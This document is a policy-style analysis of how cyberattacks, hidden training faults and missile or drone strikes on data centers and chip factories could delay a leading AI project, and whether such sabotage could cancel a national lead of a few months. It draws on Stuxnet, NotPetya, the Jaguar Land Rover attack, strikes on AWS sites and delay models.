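| 2 months | OpenBrain over DeepCent, after the theft | Assumed | 2027 in the story | *AI 2027* |
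| 3 to 9 months | OpenBrain over its US competitors | Assumed | 2027 in the story | *AI 2027* |
| About 6 months | US over China | Assumed | 2025 | Wildeford and Delaney |
| 12 to 24 months | Value of a tenfold advantage in compute | Assumed | 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 12 to 24 months | US over China by 2028, with tighter controls | Hoped for | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| 3 to 6 months | Generative AI models | Measured | May 2025 | Recorded Future |
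| 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Best public models | Measured | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) | Closed over open-weight models | Measured | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| About 8 months | US models over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Measured | May 2026 | CAISI |
| About 6 months | US models over GLM-5.2 | Measured | July 2026 | CAISI |
| 1.2 to 1.6 months | US models over Kimi K3, Intelligence Index | Measured | July 2026 | scaling01 |
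| 4.4 to 5.3 months | US models over Kimi K3, Epoch's index | Measured | July 2026 | scaling01 |
| 4.4 months | Closed over open-weight models, by task length | Measured | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| 6 to 7 months | Closed over open-weight models, in hacking | Measured | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| 64 days, then 93 days | US models over Kimi K3.1 Pro | Measured | November 4 and December 3, 2026 | Raschka |
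| About 12 weeks | OpenAI over Anthropic and Google, public models only | Measured | Late May 2026 | Calculated from Epoch AI data |

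## How long a cyberattack could hold up an AI project

A cyberattack would have to delay American AI by three to eight months to cancel the lead it probably had in late 2026. Published estimates of the delay an attack could cause range from a few days to a year, partly because they describe different kinds of damage.

### The published estimates

The lowest estimate comes from a commenter in the online debate about MAIM, who wrote that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days to weeks. The commenter reasoned that several fairly independent companies run dozens of large data center sites, and that defenders soon learn to stop any attack they have seen. The commenter gave no calculation and was writing about outages, in which machines stop working.

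Dean's estimate of "weeks or months" is for a bug that stays in a project's systems while they keep running, and Dean doesn't calculate that range. Dean's slowdown table is based on a poll of experts about a whole cyberwar, which can't be used to estimate how long one bug would delay a project.

The highest figure comes from Perrigo's April 2025 TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, which says that relatively cheap attacks could disable top data centers for months. One of them might cost only $20,000 and put a $2 billion site out of action for six months to a year. Perrigo doesn't specify the kind of attack, and the figure isn't an estimate about hacking, although people often take it for one.

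*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) includes an estimate of how long a data center would take to repair after a physical attack. Harris and Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises the US government, toured a data center with former special forces operators, one of whom described a strike that would destroy a key component. When they asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, the answer was "A year? Six months at least." This is an experienced person's quick guess about physical damage, so it applies to a cyberattack only if hackers can break equipment that is equally hard to replace.

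Perrigo also reports that someone has already attacked a critical component at an AI data center, and that the attack would have taken the site offline for months if it had succeeded. This suggests that the risk is more than theoretical, though one failed attempt doesn't show how often such attacks would work.

### From attack to recovery

After an attack, engineers have to notice that something is wrong and find the cause. They then return to the last sound checkpoint, repair or replace whatever the attack damaged, and test the system until they trust it again. If the project can make no other progress in the meantime, the delay is

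D = W + F + R + T,

where W is the work lost since the last sound checkpoint, F is the time needed to find the cause, R is the time for repairs, and T is the time needed to restore trust. The time it takes to notice the problem is already part of W, because any training done on top of an unnoticed fault may be worthless.

Suppose one attack openly shuts down a project's main data center, while another plants a fault in a training run and engineers take six weeks to discover it. The day counts in this table are invented but plausible.

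| | Obvious outage | Fault found after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost since the last sound checkpoint | 1 | 42 |
| Finding the cause | 3 | 14 |
| Repairs | 10 | 4 |
| Restoring trust | 7 | 14 |
| Total delay in days | 21 | 74 |

The hidden fault delays the project three and a half times as long, although it breaks nothing. Most of the difference comes from repeating six weeks of training. Finding the cause also takes longer, because engineers will probably look for their own mistakes first.

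Both totals are probably too high for a real project. If half of its progress comes from work that doesn't depend on the damaged systems, the delays fall to about a week and a half for the outage and a little over five weeks for the hidden fault. The project might also borrow chips to repeat the lost training faster.

A fault can also do only so much harm while staying hidden. As MIRI points out, developers measure a model's performance throughout training, so a fault that ruined the model would probably show up within days. A fault subtle enough to survive six weeks of testing might make the model only slightly worse, and the company might keep the model anyway. The longest delay could come from a fault that leaves the model just as capable but makes it impossible to trust, because the company might then have to repeat the entire run.

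Simply crashing a training run causes very little delay. Meta reported in 2024 that the training of its largest Llama 3 model stopped 466 times in 54 days, and about nine in ten of these interruptions were unplanned. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the time, so each interruption wasted at most 17 minutes on average. Engineers who deal with eight or nine stoppages a day are very good at restarting, and they may be slow to suspect that one was deliberate.

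Repairs could take far longer than ten days if an attack damages equipment. Harris and Harris found that many critical data center components are back-ordered for years, and that Chinese factories make many of them. They expect China to delay deliveries to American sites during a race without announcing a ban. They think the US government could use special powers to shorten the wait considerably.

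Engineers could take longer to trust their hardware again after an attack if the suspect part is used at many sites. Harris and Harris report that a single Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the controller chips that monitor the condition of servers. If engineers came to distrust such a common component, they might have to inspect machines at every site, including those the attacker never touched.

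### What Stuxnet cost Iran

Stuxnet is the best-known case of hackers trying to delay a national technology program, and estimates of the delay range from zero to five years. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the initial estimates of three to five years exaggerated. The book chapter *Strategic Cyber Effects* attributes an estimate of two to three years to General Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA. In an interview published by WGBH (2012), the New York Times reporter David Sanger said the official internal American estimate was 18 months to two years.

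Independent scholars estimated a much smaller effect. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, put the setback at less than three months. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and concluded that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed.

People disagree less about the physical damage than about how much time Iran lost. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type often broke, but not usually in such numbers.

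Analysts who looked at the output of Iran's enrichment plant saw hardly any effect from Stuxnet. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) used inspection data from February 2011 to show that Iran was producing enriched uranium at a steady rate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, Barzashka found that the plant's performance had improved every year, even while Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. But Barzashka admits that performance might have improved faster without the worm, so rising output doesn't rule out a delay.

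Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that Iran had raised monthly uranium production to about 150 kilograms by running more centrifuges, but that average output per centrifuge had fallen. Iran would have produced more if all the machines had worked as well as before. Stuxnet might explain some of the decline, but so might poor manufacturing or wear.

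The estimates also cover different operations. ProPublica reports the figure of 18 months to two years for Olympic Games, the whole American cyber campaign against Iran's nuclear program, while Slayton estimates the effect of Stuxnet alone. American officials had secret intelligence that outside scholars lacked, but they also had a reason to describe their own operation as a success.

The lower estimates seem better supported, because they fit public inspection data. A delay of under three months would not quite cancel even the shortest plausible American lead in AI, while a delay of 18 months would exceed the largest lead Epoch has measured. Iran's steady output also shows that a victim with spare machines can absorb a lot of damage, and a leading AI company may have far more spare chips than Iran had spare centrifuges.

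Stuxnet may have been harder to carry out than an attack on an AI project would be. Slayton estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, mainly because they needed detailed knowledge of how the centrifuges worked. Much of that knowledge was in engineers' heads, so the attackers needed human spies to get it. An attacker inside an AI company's network would find much more of what they needed in files, since the code, data and model are all digital. Slayton's argument is stronger for attacks on a data center's cooling or power equipment.

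### Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover

Companies that had to rebuild after large, obvious attacks provide more precise evidence about recovery. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware locked the Danish shipping company Maersk out of its systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that affected terminals couldn't move cargo for up to two days and that business was back to normal after two weeks (*Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations*, 2017). Staff kept goods moving with WhatsApp messages and Post-it notes. The malware hit about 7,000 companies, so it wasn't designed to keep Maersk in particular out of action.

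Maersk restored its most important systems first. It reopened its key applications within a week, according to *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017). CIO Dive reported that the company's chairman later said it had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that the job would normally take at least six months. An organization can evidently work much faster in an emergency than its usual schedule would suggest.

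The chairman also said that volume fell by only 20 percent while Maersk was working almost without computers. Over ten days, that is a loss of two days' normal volume. The financial effects lasted longer and came mostly in July and August, according to company results that the logistics institute CILT(UK) published in *A.P. Møller*.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) took much longer to recover. According to JLR (2025), it first responded to an attack in early September 2025 by shutting down all its systems worldwide. It began restarting its factories on October 8, and production was back to normal by November 14. If output rose steadily between those dates, JLR lost about eight weeks of full production. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports an estimate that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 businesses.

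Sales took still longer to recover because JLR had to ship the new cars around the world. JLR (2026) reported that it sold 43 percent fewer vehicles to dealers from October to December than in the same months a year earlier. Part of that drop was planned, because the company was retiring its old Jaguar models.

JLR chose to shut everything down, so the length of the stoppage depended on its own caution as well as on what the hackers did. An AI company that suspected a foreign state was behind an attack might be even more cautious, or it might restart early for fear of losing the race. JLR also used the downtime to speed up testing of its electric cars. AI researchers could write code and study old results during an outage, but they would soon need computers for new experiments.

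Neither company is a close match for an AI project. A carmaker has to coordinate factories and thousands of suppliers, which probably makes restarting harder than it would be for an AI project. On the other hand, neither company seems to have had to rebuild while a hostile state kept attacking it. Both attacks are well known because they did so much damage, so an average attack would presumably cause a shorter stoppage.

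Maersk's recovery fits the commenter's "days to weeks", while JLR lost close to two months of production. Judging by the worked example, a hidden fault might delay an AI project by one to two and a half months. A single cyberattack could plausibly cancel a two-month lead like the one in *AI 2027*, but it would probably fall short of a three-month lead and well short of an eight-month one. An attack could cancel these longer leads if it broke equipment that takes many months to replace.

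### Cheaper attacks in 2026

AI made hacking cheaper and faster in 2026. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September, as hackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. It said the attacks used no new methods and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

This is reassuring for ordinary companies, but it is much weaker evidence about a state that has made sabotage a top priority. Dean uses a scale of attackers developed by RAND. Near the bottom are professional hackers with a budget of up to $10,000 and several weeks. At the top are operations by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people and several years. The British agency can count only attacks that somebody noticed, and most of those were presumably much closer to the bottom of the scale.

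Good practice mostly fixes security weaknesses that many attackers already know about. A top-priority state operation can search for unknown ones or recruit an insider, though ordinary precautions would still make it slower and more expensive. A project that keeps protected copies of its checkpoints and rehearses its recovery should lose less time whether the attacker is a criminal or an intelligence agency.

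Cheaper attacks will probably make outages more frequent, but not necessarily longer. The AI agents that help hackers find flaws can also help engineers search for a planted fault and rebuild damaged systems. They can help less with lost training, which takes chips and time to repeat. AI may therefore shorten recovery from an obvious outage more than recovery from a hidden fault, which would give saboteurs another reason to prefer hidden faults.

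It's not clear whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from earlier writing that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. The answer may well differ between stealing a file, stopping a data center and secretly corrupting a model.

### The cost of defense

Tight security delays a project even if nobody attacks it. Researchers on an isolated network have to wait for permission to run certain experiments or install new tools. They can discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. They may not be allowed to use the newest models in their own work, which becomes a serious loss once those models are as good at research as they are.

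In Dean's forecast, 2,000 OpenBrain employees have access to a substantial part of the company's most valuable recent research in December 2026, but only 300 do by April 2027 and only 100 by December 2027. Dean thinks such cuts are possible because AIs take over much of the work of the people who lose access. The cuts would slow a project far more if it still depended on human researchers.

A project with a year of work left that loses 10 percent of its speed to security will finish about 1.3 months late. If it loses 20 percent, it will finish three months late, which would use up the shortest plausible American lead. These percentages are only illustrations, but even a modest permanent slowdown could delay a project as much as a hidden fault could, even if no attack ever came.

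Defensive measures change the lead only if they slow one project more than the other. If both projects slow by 10 percent, the leader stays ahead. China may have an advantage if it isolates its researchers before the Americans do, as Dean expects.

Building such defenses also takes a long time. At a workshop in November 2024, Dean's colleagues asked security professionals whether the US could protect an entire AI project against top-priority state operations in under six months, if it made this its first defense priority and spent more than $100 billion. Of the 27 who answered, six thought it could and 15 disagreed. Dean assumes that a project that can already keep out organized criminals would need about 12 months to reach this level of protection.

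Companies may put off improving security because they think it would slow them down in the race. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders probably expected little punishment for poor security, but thought improving it could make them fall behind. The researcher called this a guess. If it's right, the leading project may enter the most important months of the race with weak defenses and no time to improve them.

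An air gap might also slow some recoveries, because outside experts and replacement software have to pass through the same controls that keep many attackers out. A project could reduce this delay by keeping spare equipment and a trained repair team inside the protected site.

### Why one success makes the next harder

An attack that works also shows the victim where its defenses are weak. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarizes Barzashka's argument that the worm revealed vulnerabilities that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and may have encouraged Iran to tighten security. Barzashka suggests that Iran benefited overall. That is somewhat overstated, since Iran might have improved its security anyway. But an AI company that found a planted fault would surely look for others.

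In the worked example, the hidden fault caused a 74-day delay because nobody was looking for it. Suppose the company then starts checking for sabotage every week. If it catches a similar fault after seven days and finds the cause in another seven, and repairs and restoring trust take as long as before, the delay is 32 days, less than half as long.

If each attack caused half the delay of the one before, a campaign that began with a 74-day delay would hold up the project for at most 148 days in total, or about five months. That would be enough to cancel an American lead in the lower part of the likely range, but not one of eight months.

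A saboteur may still manage several attacks before the victim understands what is happening. Sanger reported that President Obama decided to continue the Stuxnet operation after the worm had escaped from the Iranian plant. A week later, a new version brought down 1,000 centrifuges. Attackers who expect to lose their access have good reason to use it quickly.

A state that has hacked an AI company has good reason not to sabotage it too early, because sabotage could reveal the hack and stop the state from stealing more research. National security professionals described one likely sequence to Harris and Harris, in which China lets an American company get close to superintelligence, steals what it needs, and only then sabotages the company's work while Chinese companies finish building their own. The American company would have little time left to learn from the attacks.

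The halving in this example is a guess, and a leader might not learn that fast. Weekly checks would slow its research somewhat between attacks. An attacker with much better AI might keep finding new kinds of flaws, and then the delays might not shrink at all.

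## How long physical destruction of data centers could hold it up

A missile or drone can destroy the chips themselves, which can't be restored from a checkpoint. The delay from physical attack is therefore a rough upper limit on how long sabotage could delay a project. A ruined data center can stay closed for a very long time, but a country that keeps buying chips may replace the lost computing power well before the data center reopens.

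### The attacks of March 2026

In early March 2026, near the start of the Iran war, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Fortune (2026), drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

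Within days of the drone strikes on its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). At the end of April, when it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, it said recovery would take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)). In mid-September it gave up on restoring some of the sites. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that AWS could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS designs its services to survive the loss of one zone, but the damage in Bahrain affected several (InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026)).

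The drones therefore put some sites out of service for more than six months. That fits the guess of six months to a year that Harris and Harris heard from a data center's head of security.

Amazon's customers were disrupted for much less time than its data centers were. AWS said most of them had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI company with copies of its models and code elsewhere could do the same if it could find enough chips. That might be hard, because large training runs need far more chips than an ordinary business does, and AI computing capacity is already scarce, according to the head of an Amazon partner company whom Haranas quotes.

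These were also general cloud sites close to a war, so Amazon had little reason to rush expensive new equipment to a place drones might hit again. A government racing for AGI would probably rebuild its best site much faster.

### Why new chips soon outweigh the lost ones

The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that most of the chips a project will use in two years don't exist yet, and an attacker can't destroy them in advance. Suppose that a country's installed compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, that an attack destroys a share *f* of today's stock, and that deliveries continue as planned. The country will then always have *f* less than it would have had, measured in units of today's stock. It reaches *M* times today's stock late by

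ln(1 + f/M) / ln g years.

With growth of 2.5 times a year and a loss of 90 percent, the formula gives these figures, in months after the attack:

| Stock the project needs | Arrival without an attack | Arrival after losing 90% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's stock | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Twice today's | 9 | 14 | 5 |
| Five times today's | 21 | 23 | 2 |
| Ten times today's | 30 | 31 | 1 |

Destroying a country's AI chips would delay it less the further it is from AGI. An attack that destroyed nine-tenths of them would delay the country by about eight months if it already had all the compute it needed for AGI, but by only about two months if it needed five times as much as it had.

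Growth of 2.5-fold a year is close to recent estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reported 2.6-fold annual growth in November 2026. At threefold growth, the country would replace its losses in seven months instead of eight. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence of this, and a lull between chip generations could explain the recent figures.

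### A model of strikes on AI compute

A 2026 model of strikes on American and Chinese AI infrastructure adds software progress to this kind of arithmetic. Its author measures a project by its *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed for a given level of capability, effective compute doubles with the same number of chips. The author sets targets that correspond to two milestones used by the AI Futures Project, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, and estimates how long an attack would delay each country in reaching them.

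The author takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by Dean, and the spread of chips over sites from Epoch's data. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute, which the author lowers to 9 percent by the time of the strike, assuming the US will have closed off some of China's imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. Software progress comes from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, in which more compute leads to better algorithms. Removing chips therefore leaves a project with less hardware and also slows its algorithmic progress.

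The author then compares attacks of increasing scope.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | The factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Data centers and chip supply together | A similar peak delay, which remains achievable for longer |
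| Maximal | The same, followed by 90 percent of the new compute installed each month | The longest delays |

Overall, the author estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. In the model, no strike in the last year before superintelligence causes a delay of more than three years. In a separate comment, the author described an attack on the chip supply combined with a 90 percent cut in the leading company's present and future compute. This combination delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years if it came early, but by only six months if it came just before training would have finished.

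Factories matter so much because they make the future chips that the replacement calculation depends on, and because there are so few of them. Perhaps ten leading factories make and package AI chips, and the author thinks destroying them would remove more than 90 percent of new compute for years. The formula above no longer applies if deliveries fall, but the same reasoning gives a similar result. If an attacker left every data center standing but cut deliveries to a tenth of their planned level, a stock five times today's would arrive about 28 months late instead of two.

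But destroying chip factories would not slow a country that already has the chips it needs. An attack on the chip supply is therefore most useful while AGI is several years off, when few governments would consider the threat urgent enough to bomb Taiwan. By the time the danger is obvious, the attacker has to target the data centers instead.

### Handing the surviving chips to one project

The country under attack can also make better use of its remaining compute. In the model, the government responds by giving the leading company 90 percent of the surviving compute and of any installed later. The company stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After an attack on the chip supply alone, the leading company can end up ahead of where it would have been in peacetime.

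Suppose, for example, that the leading company has 20 percent of its country's AI compute and, as the model's author assumes at the start, uses 37 percent of that for customers. That leaves 12.6 percent of the national total for research. If an attack destroys nine-tenths of the country's compute evenly and the company then receives nine-tenths of what survives, it has 9 percent of the old total for research, only 29 percent less than before. If the attack destroys half instead, the company receives 45 percent of the old total, more than three and a half times its original research compute.

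The US could probably collect a lot of compute this way. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is outside the top AI companies, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. A government would therefore have to deal with only a handful of owners. But OpenAI and probably Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so the share a government could take from others may shrink each year.

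The transfer would be slower than in the model. Chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia run different software, and a company would have to adapt its code and connect distant sites before it could use them all for one training run. Banks and hospitals would also lose services they rely on. The leading company would probably get some of the extra compute within weeks and much of the rest only after months.

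Centralizing compute in response to an attack is also a gain only if the government wouldn't have done it anyway. In *AI 2027*, the White House has a plan to do so before anyone bombs a data center. If a government has already pooled its chips, an attack destroys part of the pool and leaves no reserve to replace what was lost.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the country would keep racing and pay whatever it takes to keep construction on schedule. Yet the model's author expects that investors and insurers would hesitate to put billions of dollars into buildings an enemy had just shown it could destroy. A government could pay instead, but arranging that would take time.

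The AWS attacks don't show whether strikes on American data centers would reduce investment. Amazon still planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in infrastructure, and a few weeks before it gave up on the damaged sites it announced another $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana, which had not been attacked. Suppose strikes on the American mainland frightened investors so much that compute grew by only 1.5 times a year. At that rate, replacing a 90 percent loss would take 19 months, and the loss would delay reaching five times today's stock by five months. The fall in investment would then delay the project more than the physical damage would.

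The supply of usable chips might also fall even if nobody attacked the chip factories. Bombed substations and damaged cooling plants take time to replace, and new chips can't be used until a site has power for them. If usable deliveries fell by half and then grew at the old rate, replacing the loss would take 13 or 14 months, and the stock of chips would reach five times today's level ten months late.

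The replacement formula leaves out the research a project loses while it waits for new chips. Another 2026 calculation, using the AI Futures Project's model, found that a company with a tenth of its normal research compute would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If smaller losses slow research along the same curve, and new chips keep arriving on schedule, a project that loses 90 percent of its compute falls about six months behind in the first year. That figure is very rough, but it is three times the two-month delay in the table. An attack on data centers would therefore delay a project that depends heavily on experiments for longer than a simple count of chips suggests.

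The link between compute and software may be stronger still. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes that the length of the tasks AI can do grows in proportion to the growth of compute, because compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms. Even an ordinary slowdown in spending would then cause long delays. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, AI that can do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability would be delayed by seven years. The theory rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, and the experimental evidence for it is limited. If the theory is right, an attack on chip factories would severely slow AI progress, but a short lead would also be much less dangerous, because the leader couldn't pull far ahead using the chips it already had.

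### What the attacker would have to do

By the model author's conservative count, an attacker would have to hit several dozen data centers and factories to cause a delay of several years. A single target may contain several halls, each with its own power connection, so the attack would require more weapons than targets. The concentration of compute in large sites makes the task somewhat easier. According to Epoch AI, the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is more than threefold growth a year, faster than recent growth in total compute, so the largest site probably holds a rising share of the total.

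A physical attack would be harder for China than for the US. The US has far more sites to hit, and China's forces are less able to strike across the Pacific. China also still depends on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, including smuggled ones, so destroying the factories there would badly damage its own supply. The model's author considers a preemptive Chinese strike almost infeasible. An American strike on China's fewer data centers would be easier, though still extremely hard, so physical attack probably favors the leader more than the pursuer.

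A pursuer only a few months behind might attack just the leading company's main sites, of which OpenBrain has five in *AI 2027*. But a small strike is the easiest to repair with borrowed compute. If the leading company lost its entire 20 percent of the national total and the government gave it nine-tenths of the rest, it would have 72 percent, more than three times what it had before. The delay would be about the time the company needed to move to other companies' machines and repeat any work it hadn't copied elsewhere. The American lead would survive if the move took a month, but might not if lawyers and engineers needed half a year.

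A large campaign could clearly cancel a lead of three to eight months, since the model's typical delays are several times as long. A late strike is less certain to work, because a six-month delay would be shorter than the longest plausible lead. The attacker would also risk war with a nuclear power, and a counterstrike on its own data centers could leave it further behind than before.

Leaders who wanted the delay as time to make AI safer might find it hard to use that way. A country that had just lost its data centers would probably move its project into hardened military sites, possibly underground. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is already considering underground data centers. The attacked country's researchers would be working in secret, under generals who now had proof that a rival was willing to bomb them, and it would be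 hard to argue for caution about the AI itself.

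## How much a given delay changes the race

A project that loses a share *s* of its research speed for *T* months falls *sT* months behind schedule. Dean forecast, partly from a small poll, that by December 2027 sabotage would slow OpenBrain's research by 5 percent and DeepCent's by 40 percent. At those rates, four months of cyberwar would set OpenBrain back by 0.2 months, or about six days, and DeepCent by 1.6 months. OpenBrain's two-month lead would grow to 3.4 months. If only DeepCent attacked, the lead would shrink to 1.8 months, which would hardly matter.

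Sabotage has less effect earlier in the year. If Dean's rates rise steadily between the dates in the forecast, OpenBrain loses about a third of a month between December 2026 and December 2027 and DeepCent loses 1.4 months, most of it after August, so a whole year of cyberwar would lengthen OpenBrain's lead by only about a month.

### Slowdown of what, and for how long

The *sT* formula measures the progress lost so far. The final delay is longer if the sabotage continues until the project finishes. A project that has four months of work left and loses 40 percent of its speed takes 6.7 months to finish, so it is 2.7 months late, not the 1.6 months that *sT* gives after four months.

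The delay is much shorter if Dean's percentages measure how far a project's progress multiplier falls short on a given date, as the forecast's footnote suggests. DeepCent's multiplier rises from 10 in August to 200 in December, doubling about every four weeks. A project growing that fast makes up a 40 percent shortfall in three weeks. Dean's poll supports the longer figure of seven weeks, but the forecast is imprecise enough that its most dramatic number, 40 percent, could mean either.

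The delay also depends on what the saboteur slows down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labor and computing power for experiments contribute equally to the search for better algorithms, so the pace of the search is proportional to the square root of their product. An attack that wasted 40 percent of the researchers' time but left their computers alone would slow the search by about 23 percent, a loss of 0.9 months of progress over four months. To slow it by 40 percent, the attacker would have to take away 40 percent of the compute as well.

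### Cancelling a seven-month lead

Seven months is toward the upper end of the likely range for the American lead in late 2026. This table shows how long a pursuer would have to sabotage the leader to erase a seven-month lead, assuming the pursuer's own work continues at full speed.

| Share of speed the leader loses | Months to cancel a two-month lead | Months to cancel a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
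| 5% | 40 | 140 |
| 10% | 20 | 70 |
| 25% | 8 | 28 |
| 40% | 5 | 17.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 7 |

At the slowdown Dean expects China to achieve, cancelling a seven-month lead would take almost 12 years. With a 40 percent slowdown, it would still take a year and a half. If a hidden fault delayed the leader by two and a half months, the attacker would still need 18 months at a 25 percent slowdown to remove the rest of the lead.

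A pursuer might do better to close most of the gap by theft and the rest by sabotage. In *AI 2027*, the theft of one model cuts China's lag from six months to two. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. After such a theft, a delay of two months might be enough. The two operations could interfere with each other, though, because a company that discovers the theft will also look for sabotage.

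### When the leader is accelerating

In August 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, DeepCent's is 10, and OpenBrain is two months ahead. An attack that stops OpenBrain completely erases that lead only if the stop lasts until DeepCent has repeated OpenBrain's previous two months of work.

Dean puts OpenBrain's multiplier at 5 in April. If it grew smoothly from there, by the same percentage each month, it was about 11 in June. With *t* as the number of months since April, the two months up to August contained

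∫₂⁴ 5 · 5^(t/4) dt ≈ 34

months of ordinary research. DeepCent would need 3.4 months to cover this if its multiplier stayed at 10. If DeepCent sped up as OpenBrain had, it would need only two. (It would need five months only if OpenBrain had worked at 25 times the ordinary speed throughout.)

This illustration uses a fictional scenario and adds an assumption of smooth growth, but it shows why the same two-month stop could produce a tie or leave the pursuer well behind. Dean's figures for December make the difference larger.

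| | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's multiplier | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent's multiplier | 10 | 200 |
| Ordinary months of research in OpenBrain's last two months | 34 | 913 |
| Months DeepCent needs at a constant speed | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Months DeepCent needs if it speeds up as OpenBrain did | 2 | 2 |

Which answer is closer depends on why the leader sped up. A pursuer that builds an equally good model should get much the same help from it. But if the leader's speed comes from running many more copies of the model, a pursuer with fewer chips can't match it. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute in August, so it would probably need between 2 and 3.4 months.

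A leader could exploit this without stopping its rival. If American sabotage kept DeepCent's multiplier at 10, OpenBrain could pause for 3.4 months before DeepCent caught up, even though OpenBrain led by only two months in August.

### When nobody knows the lead or the delay

A government planning an attack, or preparing for one, would have to guess both the lead and the delay. Suppose the lead is equally likely to be two, four or seven months, the delay is equally likely to be half a month, one and a half months or six months, and the two are independent. The table shows how far ahead or behind the leader would be after the attack in each of the nine cases.

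| | Delay of 0.5 months | Delay of 1.5 months | Delay of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 2 months | 1.5 ahead | 0.5 ahead | 4 behind |
| Lead of 4 months | 3.5 ahead | 2.5 ahead | 2 behind |
| Lead of 7 months | 6.5 ahead | 5.5 ahead | 1 ahead |

The leader loses first place in two cases out of nine, or 22 percent of the time, even though the average lead (4.3 months) is longer than the average delay (2.7 months). The odds are invented, but comparing averages will also hide the risk with any other numbers that include a small chance of a very long delay.

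Both losses come from the six-month delay. If the leader could recover from the worst attack in three months, it would lose in only one case out of nine. Adding a month to every lead would not prevent either loss, because the leads in those two cases would become three and five months, still shorter than the delay. A leader worried about sabotage might therefore gain more from spare equipment and rehearsed repairs than from a slightly faster research program.

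The lead and the delay may not be independent either. A rival that is far behind has more reason to attempt something drastic, so long delays might go with long leads. If the six-month delay happened only when the lead was seven months, the leader would never lose. But long delays might instead go with short leads, because spies who had copied the leader's model would have shortened the lead and might still have access to the leader's systems. If the six-month delay always came with a two-month lead, the leader would lose one time in three.

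### The companies just behind the leader

The US had at least three strong projects in 2026, which the analysis above treats as one, and they were sometimes closer to each other in the race than to China.

Suppose that China is six months behind the leading American company, while a second American company is two months behind and a third is three. If China stops the leader for four months, the second company takes first place and is still four months ahead of China. The attack has delayed the United States by two months, and a longer stop would not delay it any further. In general, a country's delay is the smallest value of

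ℓ + D

among its companies, where ℓ is how far a company was behind the leader and D is how long the attack delays it.

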